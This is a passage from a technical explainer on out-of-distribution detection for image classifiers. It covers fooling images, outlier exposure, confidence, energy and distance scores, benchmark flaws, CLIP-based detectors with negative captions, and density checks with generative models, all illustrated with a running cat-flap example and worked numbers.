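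They also checked what the retrained ImageNet network had learned to put in its new "fooling images" class, using 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same image generator on the website Picbreeder. Although the network had not been trained on pictures like these, it put 45 of them in that class, which had partly become a label for the generator's style. The original network's top answer for these pictures was often related to the name the breeder had chosen, so retraining probably made the network worse at recognising them.

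Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on newer networks, with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class. The table gives the median confidence each search reached before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
| Evolved static, longer search | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
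| SPOOF | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against evolved static, and even there the search got the network to rank the target label first for 35.4% of labels. SPOOF, the search that changes a few pixels of a black image, reached 99.7% on the same kind of network. Retraining did slow SPOOF down, but the researchers allowed it 150,000 tries per label after retraining, compared with 50,000 before, so its before and after figures aren't directly comparable.

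Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection, but they retrained only the last layer, so each image kept the feature vector it had before. Retraining the last layer cannot separate a fooling image from a real photograph if their feature vectors are nearly the same. This may be why evolved patterns still reached 84.0% on AlexNet in their study, while Nguyen and colleagues had cut the figure to 11.7%. The two studies also differed in other ways.

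### Noise as negatives

Hein and colleagues used random noise as negatives, which requires no search. In their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of the images in each training step are photographs and half are smoothed noise. The loss on a noise image z is the logarithm of its top probability:

$$L_{\text{noise}}(z) = \max_k \log p_k(z)$$

Like the uniform target's penalty, this is lowest when all the labels have the same probability.

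CEDA trains only on the noise images it happens to draw, so a slightly different image could still get high confidence. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore looks for the worst image near each one:

1. It draws a smoothed noise image.
2. It changes the image in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence in any label. No value may move by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.
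3. It trains the network to be less confident about the result.

This is adversarial training with noise in place of photographs. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test for adversarial noise used a 200-step search, which is stronger than the one in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
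| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

With ten labels, confidence in the top label can't fall below 10%, so both methods completely solved the problem of smoothed noise. But this test was easy, because the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. The results on adversarial noise show that CEDA had learned little about images close to the smoothed noise.

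The error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET, so lowering confidence on noise did not reduce accuracy here. Both methods also made the network much less confident about house numbers, but not about classrooms or the objects in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, yet confidence on its photographs was still about 76%. Hein and colleagues say that confidence is harder to reduce when unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the training images.

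ACET also helped in the earlier test with multiplied noise, which produces many nearly blank images. The share of images that got more than 95% confidence was 99.9% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 3.4% for the ACET network. For the network trained on house numbers, the share was still 50.2% after ACET. The theorem about ReLU networks still applies to ACET networks, and multiplying the values without a limit still produced high confidence. ACET's results on noise were measured against one kind of search, so they don't guarantee the same results against others.

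### Photographs as negatives

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure, which uses large collections of real images as negatives and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. For CIFAR-10, they briefly fine-tuned a trained network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR, but other pictures of cats may have remained. If so, the method taught the network to be unsure about some real cats.

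They then tested the networks on outliers (out-of-distribution images) from other sources. For each source, they set the confidence cut-off to catch 95% of the outliers and counted how many ordinary test images it wrongly rejected, so lower figures are better. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and the negatives used with it came from a much larger ImageNet collection.

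| Outliers | CIFAR-10 network, before → after | Tiny ImageNet network, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Noise drawn from a bell curve | 14.4% → 0.7% | 72.6% → 45.4% |
| Noise with only two values | 47.6% → 0.5% | 51.7% → 49.0% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 16.2% → 0.6% | 79.4% → 0.0% |
| Photographs from other classes | 43.5% → 28.0% | 67.3% → 11.6% |
| Average over all sources tested | 34.9% → 9.5% | 66.3% → 14.0% |

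For the CIFAR-10 network, the photographs from other classes came from CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure improved the results on these photographs, whereas CEDA and ACET had hardly changed them. It also taught the network to reject noise, even though the negatives were real pictures. The Tiny ImageNet network remained poor at rejecting noise, partly because the test used only the top probability. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the probabilities of all 200 labels instead, the chance that bell-curve noise ranked as more unusual than a real test image rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

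The CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training a new network with outliers from the start took longer but gave better results. The new network had an error rate of 4.26% and wrongly rejected 6.15% of ordinary images on average.

The researchers also tried using training photographs with added noise as negatives, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. The variety of negatives mattered more than their quantity. On a combined measure of missed outliers and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, a CIFAR-10 network's score rose from 78.5% with negatives from ten CIFAR-100 classes to 85.1% with thirty, but only to 85.3% with fifty. Giving more weight to the most difficult negatives helped with the most difficult outliers, but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

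### Successors to outlier exposure

Much later work tries to find or make better negatives. MixOE, as *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it, blends a labelled photograph with an outlier, pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\, x_{\text{in}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{\text{out}}$$

An α of 0.7 would give a picture that is 70% cat and 30% bicycle. Such mixtures fill some of the gap between the two collections. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DivOE alters outliers with small adversarial changes, while DREAM-OOD makes realistic ones with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

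Other methods make negatives without outside images. VOS estimates where each class's feature vectors usually lie and picks unlikely points at the edges, as *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. *BootOOD* (2025) also makes artificial outlier features, using the features of the training images. It argues that collections of real outliers may not match the images a classifier meets later, especially when those later images closely resemble the known classes. These methods avoid collecting outliers, but their negatives depend on what the network already represents.

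*AOE* (2026) changes the target instead. It argues that a uniform target suppresses differences between the labels too strongly, which can make outliers harder to separate from ordinary images. It divides the network's own logits for an outlier by a learned number T, called the temperature, and uses the resulting softmax probabilities as the target. Suppose a raccoon photograph has logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car", which give "cat" a probability of 94.6%. With a temperature of 3, the target becomes 64% "cat", 24% "dog" and 12% "car", instead of a third each. This keeps the information that a raccoon looks more like a cat than a car. Noise has no such resemblance to preserve, so the argument against a uniform target seems weaker for noise.

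Shen and colleagues use negatives to shape the feature vectors. Their method, RecOE, learns one small set of directions that describes the features of labelled images and another that describes the features of outliers. It then measures how much of a new image's feature vector each set fails to reproduce. The score is

$$S(x) = E_{\text{out}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

where each E is the squared length of the part left over. Suppose that the labelled images vary only along the first of two features and the outliers only along the second. Leaving out some preparatory scaling, a feature vector of (0.9, 0.3) has a leftover of 0.09 for the labelled set and 0.81 for the outlier set. Its score is 0.72, which suggests a familiar image. Shen and colleagues report large improvements over recent methods. They acknowledge that the outlier directions describe only the structures in the outliers used for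 training, which stand in for everything else.

### Whether examples can teach "not a cat"

Cats have much in common, but things that are not cats may have nothing in common beyond not being cats. They include raccoons, bicycles, static and a black image with a few coloured specks. Any set of negative examples therefore covers only part of the category.

The formula for an ideal detector makes this more precise. In the notation of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the probability that an image x comes from the labelled collection is

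$$q(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

If a kind of image never occurs in either collection, both terms in the denominator are zero and the formula is undefined. Training then does not determine the network's output for such images, just as ordinary training does not determine its output for noise.

Uniform random noise avoids this only in theory. Every possible image has some chance of occurring, but no one can draw enough noise to produce even one picture that looks like a raccoon. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that learning to tell certain photographs from uniform noise teaches a network little about other photographs or other kinds of nonsense. The CEDA and ACET results on CIFAR-100 fit this argument, although those methods smoothed their noise.

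Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The researchers conclude that an "anything else" class works only if its examples share some structure and represent the inputs the classifier will later receive.

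This experiment shows the problem at its worst, because two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on varied negatives can help a network reject other kinds of input too. A network trained on house numbers, with ordinary web pictures as negatives, also became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters. A network doesn't need an example of every kind of non-cat if the features that distinguish one kind from cats also distinguish others.

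This generalisation has limits. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most of their collections of unfamiliar objects but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, and by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training photographs. A network trained to give low confidence to unusual pictures may also give low confidence to an unusual picture of a cat. Hendrycks and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they used a different network and different negatives.

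A classifier can also learn an irrelevant difference from its negatives, as the Picbreeder pictures showed. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that a network trained on photographs may likewise learn how two collections differ in appearance instead of which objects they show. If all the cats came from phone cameras and all the negatives from a web archive, the network could learn to reject images with the archive's compression marks. It might then reject a cat from the archive and accept a raccoon from a phone.

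How much this matters depends on whether anyone can predict the inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, treats an extra class as a rough upper limit on what is possible when engineers have labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, and calls this a demanding assumption. The owner of a cat flap could nearly meet that assumption by collecting pictures of the local raccoons, empty gardens and dark or faulty frames. But someone who searches for fooling images can run the search on the retrained network to look for images the negative examples left out.

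## Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Many researchers leave the classifier's weights unchanged, rather than training it on negatives, and calculate a score from numbers the network already computes. A detector then accepts an image if its score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Engineers can set the threshold without collecting images of noise or raccoons, for example by choosing one that accepts 95% of familiar photographs.

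### Confidence, level and distance

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which this literature calls the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits, so it keeps the overall level that softmax discards:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The table compares the two scores on images from the earlier worked examples.

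| Image | Logits | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 5, 2, 0 | 94.6% | 5.05 |
| Random noise | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 | 46.1% | 1.27 |
| Image with very low logits | −95, −98, −100 | 94.6% | −94.95 |
| Unfamiliar image with features (12, 7) | 17, 14, −7.5 | 95.3% | 17.05 |

Unlike confidence, the energy score easily separates the cat photograph from the image with very low logits. Both scores fail on the last image. Its features are stronger than a cat's, which raises its logits, so the energy score ranks it as the most familiar of the four.

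A third kind of score measures distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis score uses the average feature vector **μ** of each class's training images and finds the nearest one:

$$S_{\text{dist}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\, (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)$$

The matrix **Σ** records how much the features vary among images of the same class. Its inverse gives a gap less weight in directions where those images vary a lot. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 1, a gap of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along the first feature and 4 along the second. The minus sign gives familiar images higher scores.

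Suppose the class centres in the two-feature classifier are (3, 1) for "cat", (1, 3) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car", and both features have a variance of 1. The squared distances from the unfamiliar image at (12, 7) to these centres are 117, 137 and 193. The smallest is 117, so the image's score is −117. A cat photograph one unit from the "cat" centre scores −1. The threshold on the score sets a maximum distance, which the nearest-centre rule of neural collapse lacked.

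One of the many variants uses the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and each class centre, which ignores the vector's length. The unfamiliar image has a cosine of 0.98 with the "cat" centre, so this variant would accept it. Another variant measures the distance to individual training images instead of class centres. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven detection methods on a wide range of ImageNet classifiers and found that no method was best for every classifier.

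### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers usually report two figures. The first is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count the share of outliers it also accepts. Lower is better. (The figures for outlier exposure in the previous section ran the other way: the threshold caught 95% of outliers, and the errors were familiar images.)

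The second figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on any one threshold.

Suppose 20 cat photographs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four outliers have scores of 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 12.5. A threshold of 2 keeps 19 of the 20 photographs. It also keeps the outliers at 4.5 and 12.5, so the false-positive rate is 50%. The AUROC is the share of the 80 photograph-outlier pairs in which the photograph scores higher. This happens in 20 pairs with the first outlier, 19 with the second, 16 with the third and 8 with the fourth, so the AUROC is 63 out of 80, or 78.8%. A detector that scored images at random would have an AUROC of about 50% and a false-positive rate of about 95%.

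Neither figure depends on how common outliers are, though this matters a great deal in practice. If a camera takes 9,900 pictures of cats and 100 of other things, the detector in the example would refuse about 495 cats and 50 outliers, so about 91% of the images it refused would show cats.

### The digit 6 study

In 2018 most tests of detectors used small images and a single collection of outliers at a time. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, argued that such tests were too easy, because a detector in use will receive kinds of image that nobody chose in advance. They proposed a test with three collections:

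1. Train a classifier on a source collection, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Use a second collection as outliers, and choose the threshold that best separates it from the source images.
3. Test the detector on an equal mixture of new source images and images from a third collection.

The researchers ran more than 10,000 experiments on collections ranging from handwritten digits to small photographs, and also used random noise as outliers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

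The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell the source collection from the second one. It was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third. In the later version of the study, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, the best method on larger and more varied images was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before applying a threshold to the confidence. Its average accuracy was still below 80%.

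One very simple method measured the pixel-by-pixel distance from a new image to the nearest training image. On small images it did surprisingly well, beating a confidence threshold on average, but on larger and more varied photographs its performance quickly fell toward chance.

Shafaei and colleagues also tried replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, which lets a network give every label a low score. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that this change reduced errors on noise in networks trained on handwritten digits. In Shafaei and colleagues' tests, it consistently lowered the detectors' average accuracy, so a network that can give every label a low score doesn't necessarily do so when an image is unfamiliar.

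Low accuracy in this study can have two causes. A score may fail to rank outliers below familiar images, or it may rank them well but the threshold chosen with the second collection is wrong for the third. AUROC measures only the ranking. The study is therefore stronger evidence against tuning a detector on one kind of outlier than against the scores themselves.

### Outliers that belonged to a class

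Bitterwolf and colleagues found a different problem in the tests for ImageNet classifiers. Many of the supposed outliers showed something from one of the 1,000 classes. The team inspected 400 random images from each of the common test collections and left out unclear cases.

| Test collection | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
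| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors came from overlapping categories, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others came from individual pictures, such as a "striped" texture image that showed a zebra. The larger ImageNet collection also has an alley cat category, which is listed separately from the five domestic cat classes but shows the same animals.

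These mistakes penalise good classifiers. A vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole in a picture of an empty desert road. Poles are an ImageNet class, but the test counted this as a failure to reject an outlier. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so it was credited with a correct rejection. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species contained an object from a known class.

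Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace these collections. It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, and they checked each image by eye. Many of the categories resemble ImageNet classes, such as doughnuts, which look like the class "bagel", and the caracal, a wild cat that has no ImageNet label.

### Black frames, static and caracals

The same researchers made 17 simple tests from synthetic images, including several kinds of random noise, plain colours and stripes. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. These failures matter in practice because a camera fault or a covered lens could easily produce a plain black image.

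The table gives false-positive rates at 95% recall. In "two-valued noise", every colour value is either its minimum or its maximum. Two of the networks trained first on a larger ImageNet collection with about 21,000 labels, and one trained only on the standard 1,000 labels.

| Network and score | Black | White | Two-valued noise | Smoothed noise | Stripes | NINCO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
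| Vision transformer, 21,000 labels: confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 51.9% |
| Vision transformer, 21,000 labels: Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Vision transformer, 21,000 labels: cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.0% |
| ConvNeXt, 21,000 labels: confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 13.5% | 47.2% |
| ConvNeXt, 21,000 labels: Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 49.6% |
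| ConvNeXt, 21,000 labels: cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt, 1,000 labels: confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 60.5% | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt, 1,000 labels: Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 87.5% | 65.8% |
| ConvNeXt, 1,000 labels: cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 61.3% |

For these networks, a threshold on plain confidence rejects almost all of the noise. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues accepted most smoothed noise, probably in large part because it had only ten labels. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, the confidence threshold that kept 95% of familiar images was only 38% for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Random noise rarely reaches 38% when the probability is split among 1,000 labels, but images from a search such as SPOOF usually do.

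The Mahalanobis score has the best result in the table for photographs, but with both ConvNeXt networks it accepts every black image. The number of features may be part of the reason. In a space of 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1, a class's own photographs are at an average squared distance of 1,000 from their centre. A blank image that leaves most features near their average values could be closer to the centre than a typical cat. This score and two related ones each failed several synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, while the cosine score did so on only 7.

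Near misses are much harder to reject than noise. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score was the best combination overall, but it still accepted 53% of the caracals, 84% of the doughnuts and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions. With confidence alone, the vision transformer accepted 79% of the caracals. The pictures contain enough information to identify the fur seals, since a vision transformer trained with "fur seal" as one of its labels recognised 92% of them.

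Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to have better confidence scores. Across the networks Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, the average false-positive rate fell roughly in line with rising accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues had found no benefit from higher accuracy, but they compared only two network designs.

### Scoring an image against captions

CLIP makes it possible to build a detector without training a classifier for the task, because it already scores an image by the cosine between its vector **h** and the vector **e** of each label's caption, such as "a photo of a cat". A method named maximum concept matching (MCM) applies softmax to the cosines and keeps the highest probability:

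$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{e}_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{e}_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences between cosines affect the score. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a cat photograph has cosines of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20 with the captions for "cat", "dog" and "car". Its score is 99.2%. A noise image with cosines of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 scores 57.6%.

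Bitterwolf and colleagues included two versions of CLIP in their tests. With MCM, the larger version passed all 17 synthetic tests and the smaller one failed only one. When they used the highest cosine without softmax, the two versions failed 14 and 15. The level that softmax discards was more useful than MCM in the earlier example, but much less useful here. With 1,000 captions, a blank image can match one of them fairly well without matching it much better than the others. Even with MCM, the two versions accepted 67.1% and 79.8% of the near-miss photographs in NINCO.

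### Captions that mean "no"

MCM's captions, like a classifier's labels, offer no way to say "none of these". A method named NegLabel adds captions for things outside the list and measures the share of the total that goes to the real labels:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{labels}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{e}_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{labels}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{e}_c)/\tau} + \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{negatives}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{e}_n)/\tau}}$$

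Suppose the negative captions are "a photo of a raccoon" and "a photo of static". If the noise image has cosines of 0.18 and 0.22 with them, its score falls to 7.8%. The cat photograph, with cosines of 0.20 and 0.19, keeps a score of 99.9%.

In practice, nobody knows which outliers will arrive. NegLabel therefore searches a large vocabulary for words whose captions are unlike those of the real labels. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that a caption can be unlike the word "cat" and still match a particular picture of a cat. They found two kinds of error that result:

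- A single negative caption beats the correct label. For one photograph from the "triceratops" class, the caption for *Amauropelta*, a genus of ferns, got a higher score.
- Many negative captions each get a small share, and together they outweigh the correct label. If the cat photograph had a cosine of 0.20 with each of 2,000 negative captions, its score would fall from 99.9% to about 36%, even though "cat" would still be by far the best single match.

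Their own method, InterNeg, compares candidate captions with a few photographs of each class instead of with the class names. It rejects any caption that matches the photographs of some class at least as well as that class's own caption does. During use, it also converts images it has confidently refused into vectors that serve as new negative captions.

The table gives results for ImageNet labels on a benchmark that separates near outliers, which resemble the known classes, from far ones. FPR is the false-positive rate at 95% recall.

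| Detector | Far outliers: FPR | Far outliers: AUROC | Near outliers: FPR | Near outliers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.5% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 60.1% |
| NegLabel | 23.7% | 94.9% | 69.5% | 75.2% |
| AdaNeg | 17.3% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| InterNeg | 17.0% | 96.7% | 65.4% | 82.2% |

Negative captions help greatly with far outliers. With near ones, even InterNeg accepts about two thirds of the images.

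Most of InterNeg's gain comes from using the images it rejects as it runs. On an older set of four test collections, choosing better captions lowered the false-positive rate only from 25.4% to 24.1%. Adding vectors made from rejected images lowered it to 14.0%. This could suit a cat flap where the same raccoons turn up every night, but it can't help with the first image of a new kind.

One of those four collections is Places, where Xu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 27.1%. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 59.5% of the Places images show something from an ImageNet class. Even if every image InterNeg accepted was one of these, it must have rejected more than half of the images that show a known class. Many of the objects are in the background, and the estimate comes from a sample of 400 images, but a lower false-positive rate on Places is still not clearly an improvement.

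### Comparing CLIP before and after training

Engineers often adapt CLIP to their own labels with a few example photographs. The adapted model may then learn shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with a class, and match unfamiliar images too confidently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep the original model as a check. They add the original and adapted image vectors, do the same for the caption vectors, and multiply the two sums. The score for a label is then

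$$S = (\mathbf{z}_0 + \mathbf{z}_a) \cdot (\mathbf{t}_0 + \mathbf{t}_a) = 4\cos\frac{\alpha_z}{2}\,\cos\frac{\alpha_t}{2}\,\cos\theta$$

Here **z** denotes the image vectors and **t** the caption vectors, all of length 1, while 0 marks the original model and *a* the adapted one. The angle α between an original vector and its adapted version measures how much the two models differ, and θ is the angle between the two sums. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the score is at most 4 cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the two values of α.

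If the two image vectors are 60 degrees apart, the highest possible score falls from 4 to 3.46. That limit may rarely matter by itself, because real photographs in the tests of SPOOK had an average cosine of only 0.267 with their captions. This would give a total of about 1.07 if all four pairings were similar. The multiplication matters more, because a 60-degree angle between the image vectors lowers the score by 13% whatever the value of θ.

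Tamang and colleagues report that their method beats strong CLIP-based detectors on near and far outliers. They prove that disagreement lowers the score, but not that unfamiliar images cause disagreement. A nearly blank image that matches "cat" in both models would keep its high score.

Chat models that accept pictures need no list of negative captions, because they can answer in their own words. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, described a nearly blank image as black. One answer isn't enough to measure an error rate. Researchers would have to test a model on a mix of noise, blank frames and real photographs of cats, because a model that always replied "there is no cat" would be right about every noise image.

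### The objection that detectors answer another question

Li and colleagues argue that when a classifier is trained only on its own classes, none of these scores measures whether an image belongs to one of those classes. Confidence measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and distance measures whether the network's features are unusual.

A classifier's confidence can be low for a familiar image and high for an unfamiliar one. A photograph of an ordinary cat gets low confidence if the cat could be a tabby or a tiger cat. A classifier for cats and dogs may give an aeroplane high confidence if it happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

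Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem for distance by showing dogs to a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues also estimated how well any distance score could do. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar images and outliers. A real detector wouldn't have the outliers to train on. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections, so they describe the remaining errors as irreducible. But a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the true minimum error could be lower.

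Some of the detectors' other errors come from features that are irrelevant to the outliers being detected. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the outliers to choose those directions. With one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for one collection of outliers made detection worse on others.

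One possible reply is that an indirect measure can still be useful. Nothing guarantees that a network will have low confidence on noise, but rejecting low-confidence images removed nearly all the noise in the tests on ImageNet networks. Richer training can also teach a network some of the missing distinctions. With the Mahalanobis score, a vision transformer that first learned 21,000 labels accepted 27.5% of the NINCO photographs, compared with 60.0% for one trained only on the standard 1,000. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that nothing in the training guarantees it. The CIFAR-10 network that accepted most smoothed noise supports their argument.

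Another approach is to detect the classifier's mistakes instead of unfamiliar images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who describe out-of-distribution detection as "notoriously ill-defined", discuss a shift in research towards this approach. A detector should accept a cartoon cat that the classifier labels correctly, even if the training set contained only photographs, and reject a blurred cat that the classifier labels a dog. It should also reject raccoons and noise, because every available label is wrong for them. By this standard, complex detectors that had seemed the best did no better than plain confidence, and some did worse.

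### When no threshold works

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove when a threshold on CLIP's score for the best-matching label caption can separate familiar images from outliers, and when it can't. The result depends on the score gap, which is the average score of familiar images minus that of outliers. If the gap is large compared with the spread of the scores, a threshold between the two averages must work well. If it is small, any threshold that keeps the familiar images must also accept most of the outliers.

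The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can be far from an average on one side. If scores have a standard deviation σ, at most this share can be more than a distance k below their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}$$

Suppose the familiar images average 0.27, the threshold is 0.24, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.01. At most 10% of familiar images can fall below the threshold. If the outliers average 0.21, at most 10% of them can get through. If they average 0.265, at most 13.8% can fall below the threshold, so at least 86.2% get through. Raising the threshold would reject more outliers, but it would weaken the guarantee for familiar images almost as fast.

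Near misses are likely to be hard in this sense. Sekeh and Wisell prove that the gap is small when the image vectors of the outliers are closely aligned with those of the familiar images. They also show that the problem can't improve as a system learns more labels, if it pools all the captions and keeps the same threshold. Adding captions never lowers the score of the best match, so the system will still accept any outlier it accepted before. Their model treats outliers as images from other tasks that the system encounters, so it doesn't cover static or images produced by a search.

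Sekeh and Wisell credit Fang and colleagues (2022) with working out when a detector can learn to recognise outliers at all. Such learning isn't always possible. Suppose 10% of cat photographs and 40% of outliers are dark blurs that look exactly alike. However many images it trains on, a detector that accepts the blurs will accept 40% of the outliers, and one that rejects them will reject 10% of the cat photographs.

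A second difficulty remains even if cats and outliers never look alike. Two cities could have identical training photographs that include no hairless cats. In the first city, the hairless animals that later appear at the cat flap are sphynx cats, and the owner wants them let in. In the second, they are some other animal. A detector trained only on the photographs will be the same in both cities, so it will be wrong in one of them unless its designers add an assumption about which unfamiliar things count as cats.

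## Modelling what cat pictures look like

Before relying on a classifier's label, engineers could check how probable the image is. They would train a generative model on the same photographs as the classifier and reject any image to which it assigns a low probability, p(x). Random noise should fail this check whatever label the classifier gives it, since nothing like it occurs among the photographs. Christopher Bishop proposed a check of this kind in 1994, and researchers were still suggesting it in 2017, according to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The paper's tests showed that the check can fail badly.

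### House numbers that outscored the training photographs

Generative models usually treat pixel values as continuous, so they estimate a density, which is probability per unit of volume in pixel space. Researchers often report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more probable image. A model that assigned the same density to every image would score 8 bits per dimension on all of them, because each pixel value has 256 possible levels.

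Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers that should follow a bell curve. The conversion is reversible, which lets researchers calculate the exact density the model assigns to any image.

| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
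| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigned higher probability to house numbers, which were absent from its training data, than to the animals and vehicles it was trained on. The gap is about 1.1 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number has a density about 10^994 times that of a typical test photograph. The plain grey image had the highest density of all. A density cut-off low enough to keep the photographs would therefore reject the static but also keep the house numbers and the grey image.

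Two other types of generative model made the same mistake. Averaging five copies of Glow didn't help, and neither would stopping the training early, because the house numbers had a higher density throughout training. But when Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

### Why smooth images score so well

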